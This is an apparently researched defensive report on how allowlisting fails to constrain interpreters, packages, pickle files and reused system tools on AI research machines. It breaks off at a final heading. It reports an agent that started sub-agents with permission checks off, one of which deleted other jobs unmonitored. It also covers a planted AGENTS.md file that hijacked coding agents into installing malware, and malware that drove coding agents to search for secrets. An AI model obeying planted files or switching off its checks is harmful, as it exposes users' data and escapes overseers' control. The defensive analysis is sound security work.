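# Controlling interpreters, notebooks and research code where only approved binaries may run

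## What binary allowlisting checks and what it misses

Binary allowlisting is a security rule that lets a computer run only the program files an administrator has approved. A binary is a program in machine code, such as a web browser or a text editor. Antivirus software, by contrast, lets a program run unless it matches something known to be harmful. An allowlist blocks any program that is not on it, so new malware fails the check just as known malware does.

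Binary allowlisting works well on office computers, where the set of programs changes slowly. Companies that develop advanced AI also use it to protect their models, but it is less effective there because machine learning researchers constantly write and run new code, mostly in Python. Python is an interpreter, a program that reads and runs other code. Once an administrator approves Python, the machine will run any Python code it is given, including code that nobody has approved, which security staff call arbitrary code.

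### What happens when a program starts

When a user types a command or clicks an icon, the software on the screen sends a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to start the program. On Linux this request is the system call execve, which includes the location of the file to run. The kernel opens the file and checks that the user has permission to execute it. On an allowlisted machine, the kernel also identifies the program and compares it with the list, or pauses the launch while a security agent does so.

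The most exact way to identify a program is by its hash, a short fingerprint that the machine computes from every byte of the file. If one byte changes, the hash no longer matches. A hash rule covers only one version of a program, so somebody has to add a new entry after every update.

A signature rule is looser because it can cover everything a publisher releases, including future versions. The publisher signs each file with a secret key, and the machine verifies the signature with the matching public key. The check therefore depends on the publisher's key not being stolen or misused. Attackers have repeatedly stolen or abused Microsoft's code-signing keys and used them in further attacks, according to a study by the US research organisation RAND (2024) on how AI companies can protect their models from theft.

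A path rule is the loosest kind and approves anything in a particular folder. It works only if ordinary users, and malware running with their permissions, cannot write to that folder.

The operating-system kernel loads a file into memory and starts it only if the file matches a rule. This check covers only the file's identity at launch. It does not restrict which documents the program later opens or where it sends data, and it does not prevent an attacker from taking the program over through a flaw in its code.

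If a researcher compiles a small C++ program on such a machine, the new file will not start unless it is in an approved folder, because its hash is not on any list and no publisher has signed it. The researcher can still run the same calculation by writing it in Python.

### One script, two commands

The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* illustrates the difference with a shell script, a text file of commands for the interpreter sh. A user can start the script in either of these ways:

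```
./script.sh
sh script.sh
```

With `./script.sh`, the user asks the operating-system kernel to execute the script itself, so the kernel checks whether the user has permission to execute the file and whether the policy allows it. Some allowlisting products check only machine code and skip the policy check even in this case. The script's first line specifies its interpreter, which the kernel also loads.

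When a user runs `sh script.sh`, the operating-system kernel checks sh, finds an approved system program and starts it. sh then opens the script with an ordinary request to read a file, as a text editor would, so the kernel makes no execution check on the script. Leaving the script off the allowlist or removing its execute permission therefore blocks `./script.sh` but not `sh script.sh`, which runs the same commands with the same effect.

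Machine learning researchers routinely run training scripts with Python, which works the same way as running script.sh with sh. Interpreters also accept code that a user types at a prompt or passes along with the command, in which case there is no script file on disk to hash.

When Python reads a file, the operating-system kernel cannot determine whether the contents are a spreadsheet or a program, because that depends on what Python does with them afterwards. Linux now offers a check that an interpreter can request before it runs a script, but the check works only if the interpreter's developers have added that request.

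Some interpreters are also more dangerous than others. The Linux kernel documentation contrasts a Python script on a server, which can make arbitrary system calls and reach arbitrary files, with the JavaScript engine in a web browser. The browser should already confine JavaScript to a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the machine. A malicious web page and a malicious Python script both run arbitrary code, but the script is the greater worry because it has more access to the system.

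### Model weights and the code that can read them

The most valuable thing a program can reach on an AI company's machines is the model's weights. These are the numbers adjusted during training, often hundreds of billions of them, and they hold nearly everything the model has learned. RAND cited estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process). Somebody who steals the weights avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model.

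The loss is more than commercial. Nobody can recall a stolen model, and Anthropic points out in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that thieves could run one on their own hardware, beyond the reach of the company's monitoring and safeguards.

Any code that can read the weights could be used to copy them, even if it doesn't look like a copying program. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight when given its number. A loop that calls this seemingly harmless function enough times extracts the whole model. RAND's other example is closer to everyday research and involves the loss function, which measures how far a model is from its target during training. If engineers can supply any loss function and see the result, they can write one whose result carries information about the weights, and repeat the process until they have them all. RAND adds that many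 existing workflows, including popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings, routinely give full access to the weights.

How much defence this calls for depends on the attacker, and RAND grades defences accordingly, from SL1 for amateurs up to SL5. The upper three levels matter most for frontier models:

- **SL3:** the system can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees.
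- **SL4:** it can likely thwart most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, of a kind that the most capable can carry out more than 100 times a year.
- **SL5:** it could plausibly thwart most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority, a standard that RAND in 2024 considered out of reach for the time being.

At SL3, RAND asks for an inventory of all software and a blocklist of programs known to cause problems. Strict allowlisting begins at SL4, where only trusted applications may run on devices with access. An application joins the list only after a thorough review has found no significant vulnerabilities, "unless an important business need exists". RAND concedes that popular machine learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they depend on so many outside packages. Securing them or building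 an in-house replacement would take a very significant effort.

That exception for business need gets only one sentence, but it seems to cover exactly the software that would fail the review, since an AI company can't do research without a machine learning platform. Passing the review wouldn't solve the problem either, because the review is meant to find vulnerabilities, and Python is designed to run whatever code it receives. A company could fully meet RAND's allowlisting requirement, with a vulnerability-free interpreter on the list, and users could still run an unapproved script with `sh script.sh`.

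RAND relies on more than allowlisting to protect the weights. One of its SL3 options explicitly lets authorised researchers run arbitrary code beside the weights but limits how much data can leave. The experts it interviewed disagreed about the upper levels: some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The most controversial measures were those at SL4 and SL5 that would most reduce productivity and collaboration. A strict review of every research tool is surely one of these.

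### What Anthropic has said about its own allowlist

Anthropic has described its use of this control several times. Its web page on the history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 plan to enforce "binary authorization" on every endpoint (staff laptops and similar devices), with a strict process for approving any software that needs local installation.

Anthropic had the allowlist in place by May 2025, when it was introducing ASL-3, its own standard for models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The security half of that standard aims to stop most attackers from stealing model weights. It does not cover state-backed groups that target the company specifically, or sophisticated insiders, defined as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. Anthropic reported that the allowlist works with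 software that detects and responds to suspicious activity, and that the combination "blocks execution of less sophisticated malware on Anthropic devices". The company listed this as a defence against the compromise of employee devices, one of six routes of attack it considered.

This modest claim is about right, given how allowlisting works. Crude malware tends to arrive as a program file, which the launch check catches, but a more careful intruder uses the interpreters already on the machine instead of bringing a program.

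Anthropic later described the control more confidently, writing in its Risk Report of February 2026 that only pre-approved software can execute on employee devices, and that this can block malware and "unauthorized code from running regardless of how it arrives". That is fair for program files, but it would hold for scripts only if something besides the binary check governed the interpreters. The report's two sentences on the control mention neither scripts nor interpreters, though Anthropic may well have such a measure and prefer not to disclose it.

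Anthropic's next Risk Report, from August 2026, still names allowlisting among ten controls for protecting model weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but redacted them and did not identify which six, so an outsider cannot tell whether allowlisting is among the controls with a known weakness.

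### Laptops, clusters and weight servers

Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 statements about allowlisting concern employee devices. These devices should not hold model weights, since RAND asks companies to keep weights on servers and off laptops even at SL2. An allowlist on a laptop differs from one on a server that holds weights, and an allowlist on a research cluster differs from both.

**Staff laptops** suit allowlisting best. Most employees use a stable set of programs, and approving a new one can wait a day. Laptops matter because they hold the means of reaching other machines. RAND recounts how intruders broke into the password company LastPass. They exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, installed a keystroke logger, and used the captured password to reach sensitive company material. An allowlist on that computer might well have stopped the keystroke logger,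 if it came as a separate program file. It would not have stopped the attack on the media software, which the owner had presumably chosen to install.

Even on laptops, though, running newly written code is now routine. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that most of its staff who used Claude Code, its AI programming agent, let it change code and run simple commands, such as tests, without asking each time. A program the company has approved can therefore run code seconds after a model writes it, before anyone has read it.

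**Research clusters** are large groups of linked machines on which researchers train and test models. A cluster's list of approved binaries has to include Python, compilers and the servers behind notebooks, the interactive documents in which researchers write and run code piece by piece. Once these programs are approved, the launch check will allow almost anything a researcher, or an intruder with a researcher's account, wants to do.

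In an incident that ai.rud.is takes from the August 2026 report, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted many other jobs. Monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the additional agents, and Anthropic discovered the incident because the jobs were gone. Nothing in the account suggests that an unapproved program ran.

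**Servers holding weights** can have far stricter allowlists if they do only a few things. A server that answers customers' questions runs the same software every week and may not need a general-purpose interpreter. At SL3, RAND asks that any code with access to the weights offer only simple forms of access and use as little outside code as possible. At SL4 it adds, where the technology is available, a protected area of the processor that runs only audited, signed code specified in advance. On servers this restricted, approving a program comes close to approving what it will do.

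Research needs the weights too. RAND counts fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained large model, as part of the research environment. Fine-tuning combines the most sensitive file a company owns with code that changes by the hour. Companies can separate some of this work from the weights, but the effect on productivity is still uncertain. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built prototype environments to measure how much extreme security would reduce productivity.

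A launch check by itself cannot constrain code that somebody wrote minutes ago. If an administrator approved Python last month, the check allows Python to start, and Python can then run a script written this afternoon.

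## Listing every way unapproved code can run on a machine learning host

To close this gap, a security team first has to find out which kinds of code its machines run. A training job runs the script a researcher names on the command line, along with code from thousands of library files and sometimes from settings files or the model file itself. Most people would list the script first and might overlook the rest. The surest way to find all of it is to follow one real job and record everything it loads.

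### Tracing one job

The inventory has five steps:

1. Pick a job that researchers run every week. Include its preparation, such as installing packages and downloading a model.
2. Run the job while recording every program launch with its full command line, every file the job opens and every library it loads into memory as machine code. Linux has tracing and audit tools for this, and Python can list each module it imports.
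3. Separate the files that contain code from those that contain only data.
4. Mark which code the allowlist checked, and note who can change the rest.
5. Repeat with other kinds of job and after big upgrades, because a trace covers only what one run happened to load.

Separating code from data is the hardest part because some files are both. Salaün (2024), in *[RFC PATCH v19 1/5] exec*, a message to other Linux developers about the check that interpreters can request, proposed a test. A file counts as code if somebody could use or abuse its format to leak or change any file they like, or to make any system call. Under this test, a photograph is data and a Python module is code. PostScript, a format for printed pages, is harder to classify because it is a full programming language that people mostly use for drawing.

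The test excludes bugs in the program that opens the file. A crafted photograph might exploit a flaw in an image viewer, but the remedy is to patch the viewer.

Salaün trusts system files that nobody can tamper with, and distrusts anything in user-owned files or passed straight to an interpreter. On a research machine, then, who can change a file matters nearly as much as what the file is. A library in a folder that only administrators can change is less worrying than the same library in a researcher's home directory, where any program running under that researcher's account can rewrite it.

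### What a small fine-tuning job loads

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a small language model on one graphics processor. The script uses PyTorch, the most common library for building models, and Transformers, a library from Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site for sharing models. The counts below are rough estimates for a typical installation, and a real job could easily load half or twice as much.

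| What the job loads | Estimated number | Does the launch check see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Programs started | 5 | Yes |
| Python modules | 3,000 | No |
| Shared libraries, including compiled extension modules | 200 | Not at launch, though some products also check libraries |
| Settings and model files | 10 | No |

The five programs are the shell, Python and a few small helpers that libraries start, for example to identify the hardware. Extra processes that prepare training data may not add to the count, because Linux can copy a running Python process without launching a program file.

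By these figures, the launch check covers about one file in 600. Most of the other files come from well-known packages and rarely change, unlike the researcher's own script.

### Code that Python reads for itself

**Script files** are the simplest route, as in the `sh script.sh` example. Script enforcement, which extends the allowlist to scripts, can block this route if the interpreter supports it.

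**Code without a file** can be passed to Python as a command-line argument or through standard input, which lets one program send text to another. Because there is no file to check, the interpreter itself has to block such code. Blocking all of it would be disruptive, because job launchers and AI coding agents often pass Python short pieces of code this way. A trace that records only files will also miss this code, so the inventory needs full command lines.

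**Imported modules** run as soon as Python imports them. Python searches for a module by name in a list of folders, usually starting with the one that holds the script, so a stray file there can replace a library with the same name. Python also saves compiled copies of modules to save time and may run those instead of the source files. A check that covers only source files would miss the compiled copies.

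**Start-up hooks** run before the first line of the researcher's script. When Python starts, it looks in its package folder for files ending in `.pth`. These files mainly add folders to the list Python searches for modules, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with an import instruction. It then imports a module called `sitecustomize`, if one exists. Administrators use these hooks for set-up work, but an intruder who can add one can run code in every later Python process in that environment. Python has an option to skip this stage, but it also hides the installed packages, so most research jobs would fail. Making the package folder read-only while jobs run and raising an alert when a new hook appears is more practical.

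**Compiled extension modules** are shared libraries of machine code that Python loads into its own process. NumPy and PyTorch do most of their arithmetic in them. The operating-system kernel doesn't treat loading a library as a program launch, but it can still block some loads. An administrator can forbid execution from a storage volume, and Salaün notes that Linux enforces this when a process maps a library from that volume into memory. Linux doesn't check the library file's own execute permission when mapping it. Salaün considers this acceptable because a process could copy the file's contents into memory and make them executable there anyway.

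Salaün adds that in a secure environment, the software that loads libraries should request the same check as a script interpreter does. Otherwise a user could use an environment setting to make an approved program load an unapproved library.

### Packages that carry malicious code

Researchers constantly install packages, mostly using pip to download them from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. A package may come as source code, in which case pip runs the package's own build instructions, or as a ready-made wheel, which pip only unpacks. OffSeq's *nebulallm (PyPI) · Malicious Code* (2026) describes a package that replaced the normal install step with harmful code, so installing it was enough to run the attack. A company can block this by accepting only wheels, but a wheel can still contain a malicious module or start-up hook.

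According to PyTorch, people who used pip to install its nightly test version for Linux between 25 and 30 December 2022 also received a malicious copy of a component called torchtriton. PyTorch kept the real one on its own index, but pip installed the PyPI version when both indexes had a package with the same name, so the attacker only had to register that name on PyPI. The fake included a separate program file that ran when a user's code imported the package. The program uploaded SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. An allowlist based on hashes could have stopped the program from starting, but a path rule that approved everything in the package folder would have allowed it to run.

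Attackers compromised LiteLLM, a library that lets software use many companies' language models through one interface, twice in 2026. Neither attack depended on a new program file. On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists a tampered module in both and a start-up hook in 1.82.8. The version matters when checking whether a machine ran the malicious code, because 1.82.7 did nothing until a program imported the package, whereas installing 1.82.8 was enough (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*).

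PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before it quarantined them. The number of affected machines is probably lower, since automated builds download the same package repeatedly. LiteLLM put the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI's longer figure is more believable because PyPI did not receive the first report, from FutureSearch (2026), until 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload.

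The October attack went further, because the malicious version came out through LiteLLM's own release system. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports three extra files in all seven wheels of the release. A 12-byte start-up hook imported a module that collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, browser passwords and tokens for AI tools. A `sitecustomize` module started a background process that repeated the theft every hour and downloaded new code to run. Both modules ran whenever any Python process started on the machine, even one that never used LiteLLM.

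The attackers got in with an access key that LiteLLM had published by mistake in May. The company noticed the mistake but never revoked the key, according to Wang's *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (2026). On 10 October the attackers used the key to gain the same access as the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, where the company keeps its code, and then the access of two engineers. On 21 October they pointed the release system at a malicious copy of the code. Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office, but LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week to publish fixes faster. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the attackers uploaded the malicious release at about 11:40 UTC and PyPI quarantined it at 13:23.

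Less than a month later, attackers used start-up hooks again, this time in a Microsoft package for building AI agents. Two malicious releases appeared 33 minutes apart on 17 November, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026). OpenSourceMalware's *Official Microsoft agent-framework PyPI package compromised* (2026) stresses that they came from the legitimate publisher. A check on the publisher's name would therefore not have caught them. The code stole stored credentials and also requested new ones from cloud services, so changing the stored passwords afterwards was not enough.

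An allowlist can still interrupt some of these attacks. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026) dates the malicious releases of PyTorch Lightning, a popular training library, to 30 April. *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the hidden code ran when the library was imported, then downloaded Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to carry out the main part of the attack. An allowlist that didn't include Bun would have blocked it from starting, but the first stage would already have run inside Python.

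PyPI recommends two habits that would have helped more. One is using a lock file, which records the exact hash of every package so that pip cannot silently fetch a newer version. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installs had no fixed version and took the latest. The other is waiting, say, three days before installing any new release. That would have kept out all the malicious LiteLLM, Lightning and Microsoft releases, which were gone within about a day. It might not have kept out the fake torchtriton, which people could install for five days. Waiting also delays security fixes, so PyPI advises companies to pair it with a scanner that lets urgent updates through.

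### Configuration files that contain code

Machine learning projects keep many of their settings in files that look harmless. Some are ordinary Python files that the job imports. Others are text files that name a Python class or function for the job to load, so anyone who can edit the text has some choice over what runs. Salaün's test covers both kinds of file, as well as the settings for seccomp, a Linux feature that filters a program's system calls. Salaün argues that changing a program's system calls is similar to injecting code into it.

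A settings file can also do harm without containing any code. Singh traced the implant in the October LiteLLM release to a single line added to the build settings, which copied a folder of malicious files into the finished package. The folder was missing from the published source archive, so a reviewer who read the archive would have found only that line. An inventory should therefore include build settings as well as the settings a job reads while it runs.

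The safest settings formats hold only values such as numbers and text. If a job needs to choose between functions, the program can accept only names from a short fixed list.

### Model files that run code when opened

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. PyTorch uses it to save models, so a file of weights is often a pickle file or an archive containing one. Such a file contains a small program as well as numbers.

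Python runs this program on a simple virtual machine, which keeps its working values on a stack, a pile where each instruction can add or remove items. To rebuild one array of weights, the virtual machine does roughly the following:

1. It reads the name of a Python function that builds arrays, imports the function and puts it on the stack.
2. It adds the function's arguments, such as the array's shape.
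3. It calls the function with those arguments and puts the finished array on the stack.
4. It reaches a stop instruction and returns the array to the program that opened the file.

The weakness is that the file's author can name almost any function that Python can import, including one that runs operating-system commands, and the virtual machine will call it. The harmful code runs during loading, before the researcher has used the model.

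This behavior is part of pickle's design, so a patch could not remove it. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall* that a Python class can specify which function should rebuild its objects, which lets pickle save almost anything. Researchers have found pickle models on Hugging Face that steal credentials or give an attacker remote control of the machine. The launch check does not stop these models because Python opens them as data files.

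Pickle is becoming less common in new models but remains widespread. Kellas and colleagues found it in about 45 percent of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it in 9.3 percent of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the earlier study included older repositories, which people still download in large numbers.

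**Safetensors**, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, avoids the problem because its files store weight values and have no instruction for importing or calling a function. Many repositories also keep a pickle copy, however, so a company needs to make sure that its jobs load the safetensors file.

**Weights-only loading** is PyTorch's safer way to open a pickle file. It still runs the file's instructions but allows only a short list of functions that models normally need, and it has been the default since PyTorch 2.6. The main difficulty is compatibility. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4 percent contained at least one model that this mode cannot load.

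Users can add functions to the list, but they have to judge which ones are safe. Some libraries switch the protection off instead. The language library flair does this in its loading function, so a researcher who uses flair may not realise that the protection is off. An inventory should include a search for this setting in installed libraries as well as in researchers' own scripts.

PickleBall, a tool built by Kellas and colleagues, analyses each library's source code to work out a list of permitted functions for that library. In their tests, it blocked all 84 malicious models but loaded only 79.8 percent of the harmless ones.

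Scanners inspect a model file before anyone loads it, but they flag some harmless files and miss some malicious ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 25.1 percent of the harmless models that Qin and colleagues gave it. PickleScan and two other scanners also failed to examine any of the malicious test files built so that PyTorch could find the pickle data inside an archive but the scanners could not. Qin and colleagues also found a new way to hide a dangerous function's name from scanners, which ModelScan missed every time. Their own scanner, DITTO, caught all 92 malicious models in a benchmark they had assembled and wrongly flagged only 0.7 percent of the harmless ones. That is a large improvement, but attackers have not yet had much time to adapt to it.

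A machine that can reach frontier weights should accept only safetensors files. Staff can convert outside models on an isolated machine first. The same rule should cover checkpoints that a company's own training jobs save, because if a job reloads a pickle checkpoint from shared storage with weights-only loading switched off, anyone who can write to that storage can run code inside the job.

A model repository can also hold ordinary Python files, usually because the model has an unusual design that Transformers does not include. Transformers runs these files only if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`, but publishers often tell users to do so. Safetensors does not prevent this, because the code is in a separate file from the weights. The publisher can also change the code after a company has reviewed it. The company can avoid running the changed code by copying the reviewed version to internal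 storage and having every job load that copy.

### The finished inventory

A complete inventory also has entries for notebook cells, GPU code that a job compiles as it runs, and system tools that were already on the machine. The other routes look like this:

| Route | Does the launch check see it? | What could control it |
|---|---|---|
| Script file | Only the interpreter | Script enforcement |
| Code in an argument or standard input | Only the interpreter | An interpreter that refuses such code, or a restricted runtime |
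| Imported module | No | Script enforcement that covers imports; read-only package folders |
| Start-up hook | No | Read-only package folders; alerts on new hooks |
| Compiled extension module | Not at launch | A check when the library loads; storage that forbids execution |
| Package installation | Only the installer and any programs it starts | Lock files, a waiting period and an internal store of reviewed packages |
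| Configuration file with code | No | Formats that hold only values; script enforcement for the rest |
| Pickle model file | No | Safetensors; weights-only loading where conversion is impossible |
| Python code in a model repository | No | A reviewed internal copy, with `trust_remote_code` off by default |

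## Limiting installed tools that intruders can reuse

The inventory also has to cover the system tools that were on the machine before any job started. Intruders often use these tools instead of malware, a practice called living off the land. Somebody who has stolen a researcher's password might explore the machine with its shell, pack files with its archive program and send them out with its file-transfer tool. The allowlist would not block any of these programs because an administrator has approved all three.

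Two public catalogues list tools that intruders can reuse this way. LOLBAS covers Windows files that carry Microsoft's signature and have some "unexpected" function beyond their intended use, according to the LOLBAS project's *Living Off The Land Binaries and Scripts (and now also Libraries)*. GTFOBins covers programs on Unix systems, including Linux, that can get around security restrictions on a badly configured machine. Each catalogue has a few hundred entries. IT-Online reports that the security company Sophos found that intruders had abused 187 different Microsoft programs across nearly 200 cases from the first half of 2024.

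A security team can compare its software inventory with the catalogues. A match is a reason to ask who needs the tool, but not enough reason to restrict it, since even Python is in GTFOBins. The team also has to add its own entries for software that public catalogues can't cover, such as an in-house job launcher.

### Volt Typhoon and the CISA guide

The best-documented case is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes these methods in its advisory on the group, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. The group usually got in through a flaw in internet-facing network equipment, then obtained administrators' passwords and logged in with them. After that it rarely used malware. Its members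 typed commands by hand, using Windows' own tools to map the network and copy the database that holds every user's hashed password. In some organisations they kept access for at least five years.

An allowlist would have blocked a small part of this, because the group sometimes brought in programs, including a well-known password stealer. But in one intrusion it downloaded an outdated copy of a genuine Microsoft library and used it to extract passwords. A rule that trusts everything Microsoft has signed would probably have allowed the library.

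CISA believes the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis, so it had little need to copy large files out of the network. Someone stealing model weights has to do so, which gives defenders one more chance to detect the intrusion.

CISA (2024) published a guide to how intruders reuse installed tools, with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from four other countries. It warns that defenders can wrongly treat an administrative tool as safe for everyone because it has a good hash or signature. CISA's own teams, which break into networks with permission, often found such tools open to every user, and defenders rarely detected the teams using them. The guide still recommends allowlisting, partly because a shorter list of permitted programs leaves less activity to monitor.

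Criminals have kept using the same methods. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025 and reports a 19 percent rise in abused Microsoft programs, with the top 15 in nearly the same order as a year earlier. The Hacker News' *Threat Actors Don't Want Better Attacks. They Want Repeatable Ones* (2026) reports that built-in tools appeared in 84 percent of the serious incidents Bitdefender examined. Markovic's *How RMM abuse gives attackers a way in* (2026) reports that remote management software, which IT staff use to control computers from a distance, appeared in 45 percent of the incidents Huntress recorded in early 2026. All three figures come from security companies' own casework. Most of the organisations in the Sophos cases had fewer than 1,000 employees, so the percentages may not apply to a large AI company.

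Use of Impacket, a Python toolkit that intruders use to steal passwords and run commands on other machines, rose 83 percent in a year. Sophos therefore advises companies to block Python wherever they don't need it, at least on workstations where nobody develops software. An AI company can do this for its lawyers and accountants, but it can hardly block Python for its researchers.

### AI agents already on the machine

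AI coding agents give intruders a more flexible tool than any in the older catalogues. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. The Stack reports that these versions were available for five hours. According to Okta's *The s1ngularity attack*, the install script looked for command-line agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* explains that the script then used these agents to search the machine for sensitive files. The malware also stole access tokens and SSH keys, and uploaded what it collected to public GitHub repositories that it created in the victims' accounts.

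*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes a later case that required even less from the attacker. In October 2026, the company Forever Security found a file among a customer's downloads that instructed the customer's AI coding agent to install a package already known to be malicious. Forever Security stopped the agent before any code ran, but could not work out how the file had got there. In the company's tests, similar files hijacked both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

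Coker (2026) reports in *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* that Google's threat researchers have also found malware that hides files in the project folders of AI coding assistants, where they look like normal developer files. The researchers also saw spies and extortion gangs increasingly target companies' AI models and research in the second quarter of 2026. Coding agents therefore belong in the inventory. Researchers may need them on workstations and development machines, but they are unnecessary on servers that only run a finished model.

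### Which tools research needs

The table sorts the tools on a machine learning host by function.

| Tools | Possible misuse | Does research need them? | Where a company can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters | Running any code | Yes, constantly | Weight servers whose software is fully compiled |
| Compilers | Building new programs or libraries on the spot | Often, for extension modules and GPU code | Weight servers, if another machine does the compiling |
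| File-transfer tools | Bringing in more tools, sending files out | Yes, though an internal store can supply most packages and data | Weight servers, and cluster machines that use the internal store |
| Cloud storage clients | Copying very large files to an outside account | Yes, for data sets and checkpoints | Weight servers that receive their model another way |
| Container and cluster schedulers | Starting programs on other machines | Yes, to submit jobs | Weight servers, and jobs that never start other jobs |
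| Debuggers | Reading another program's memory | Yes, when jobs crash or stall | Weight servers |

Removing other tools does little to limit an intruder if an interpreter such as Python stays installed. Python can open network connections without a file-transfer tool, and an intruder who finds the right credentials can use it to do much of what a cloud storage or scheduler client does. Removing these tools from a research image may stop a careless intruder and make the logs easier to read, but it won't stop a competent one.

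Some machines have compilers that nobody deliberately installed. The SANS Internet Storm Center notes that Microsoft's .NET Framework, a common Windows component, includes several. The launch check stops a newly compiled program, but an approved interpreter may still be able to load a newly compiled library.

Schedulers need particular care because they are designed to run code on other machines. Researchers need permission to submit jobs under their own names, not to manage the cluster. Kubernetes, a widely used container scheduler, gives each container a credential for contacting Kubernetes by default. Most training jobs never use this credential, so administrators can turn it off for them.

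Debuggers are a direct risk to weights because they can read the memory of a program running a model, which contains the weights. Researchers can usually do without a debugger on the weight server by reproducing the fault on another machine with a small dummy model. This takes longer, and some faults appear only at full scale.

### Four ways to limit a tool

The most reliable option is to remove the tool from the image, the template from which a machine or container starts. CISA recommends inventorying the software on each host and removing anything the host doesn't need. The administrator should also take the tool off the allowlist. Otherwise an intruder can bring in another copy, and a hash or signature rule will accept it. For Windows, Microsoft publishes a list of its own programs that companies should consider blocking.

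*A Loader With No Command Line* (Shetty, 2026) describes an intrusion Shetty investigated, in which the victim downloaded an archive of seven files. Four were genuine, signed parts of Python. The attacker had written the other three, none of which was a program file. Blocking Python's hash everywhere would have broken developers' machines, but a company could block Python on computers that don't need it and, elsewhere, allow it to run only from the folder where administrators install it.

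If some people need the tool, the next option is to **restrict it by user or job**. A debugger might be available only to the team that maintains the cluster, and a cloud storage client only to jobs that load data. CISA found that PsExec, a Microsoft tool that runs commands on other machines, had overly broad exceptions because administrators used it regularly. Limiting the account's rights is equally important. In Shetty's case, the attacker failed to install a remote access program because the user's account had too few rights.

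Where a tool has to stay available, administrators can **restrict network destinations**. CISA says that back-end servers generally don't need internet access, and that those that do should reach only essential destinations. This also works against a Python script that makes its own connections, so on a research cluster it is probably more useful than deleting tools. The rule has to be narrow, because allowing a cloud provider's whole address range lets an intruder send files to their own account with that provider. The company should allow only its own storage accounts, and check the account as well as the address.

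The last option is to **record what the tool does** and compare it with a baseline of normal activity. It comes last because a record doesn't stop anything by itself. Somebody has to notice the unusual entry, and by then an intruder may already have taken the file. The records should go straight to a separate system that the machine's users cannot alter, since Volt Typhoon selectively deleted logs. They also have to be kept long enough for someone to review them. Sophos found firewalls that kept logs for only seven days by default, and some for only 24 hours.

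Recording a tool's arguments (the options and file names that follow its name in a command) often shows whether the tool is being used normally. An interpreter's arguments may show only the name of a script. In the case Shetty investigated, they showed nothing, because Python read its instructions from a settings file at start-up. A useful record therefore includes the files the interpreter opened and the addresses it contacted.

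### Why baselines are noisy on research clusters

A good baseline records which account normally runs a tool, when, with what arguments, and which program starts it. CISA gives the example of a text editor that suddenly starts a network tool. This is rare enough on an office computer to investigate every time, but researchers and their coding agents do such things routinely, and a new experiment often uses new arguments, libraries and data.

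On a large cluster, even a small share of unusual events produces too many alerts to check. If a cluster records two million program launches a day and only one in a thousand looks new, that makes 2,000 alerts a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 21 analysts working eight hours a day, and nearly all the alerts would come from ordinary research.

Loosening the rules cuts the number of alerts but leaves more room for an intruder. It is better to alert on a few events that research rarely produces, such as a debugger reading another user's process or a job contacting an unfamiliar storage account. Expected behavior is also easier to define for automated accounts than for people. CISA suggests specifying the hours when each automated account may run, the machines it may contact and the accounts it may affect.

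Time of day is weaker evidence of an intrusion when a person uses the account. Sophos found that 88 percent of ransomware attacks began outside business hours, but CISA thinks Volt Typhoon may sometimes have avoided using stolen passwords at those hours so as not to raise alarms. Researchers also start long jobs at night. A baseline learned from past logs may also include the activity of an intruder who arrived years ago.

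Weight servers avoid most of these problems. Engineers know which programs such a server should start and which machines it should contact, so they can write the baseline from its design rather than from old logs. After start-up, it may launch nothing except a regular health check. If a shell starts on one, somebody should investigate immediately.

### A research image and an inference image

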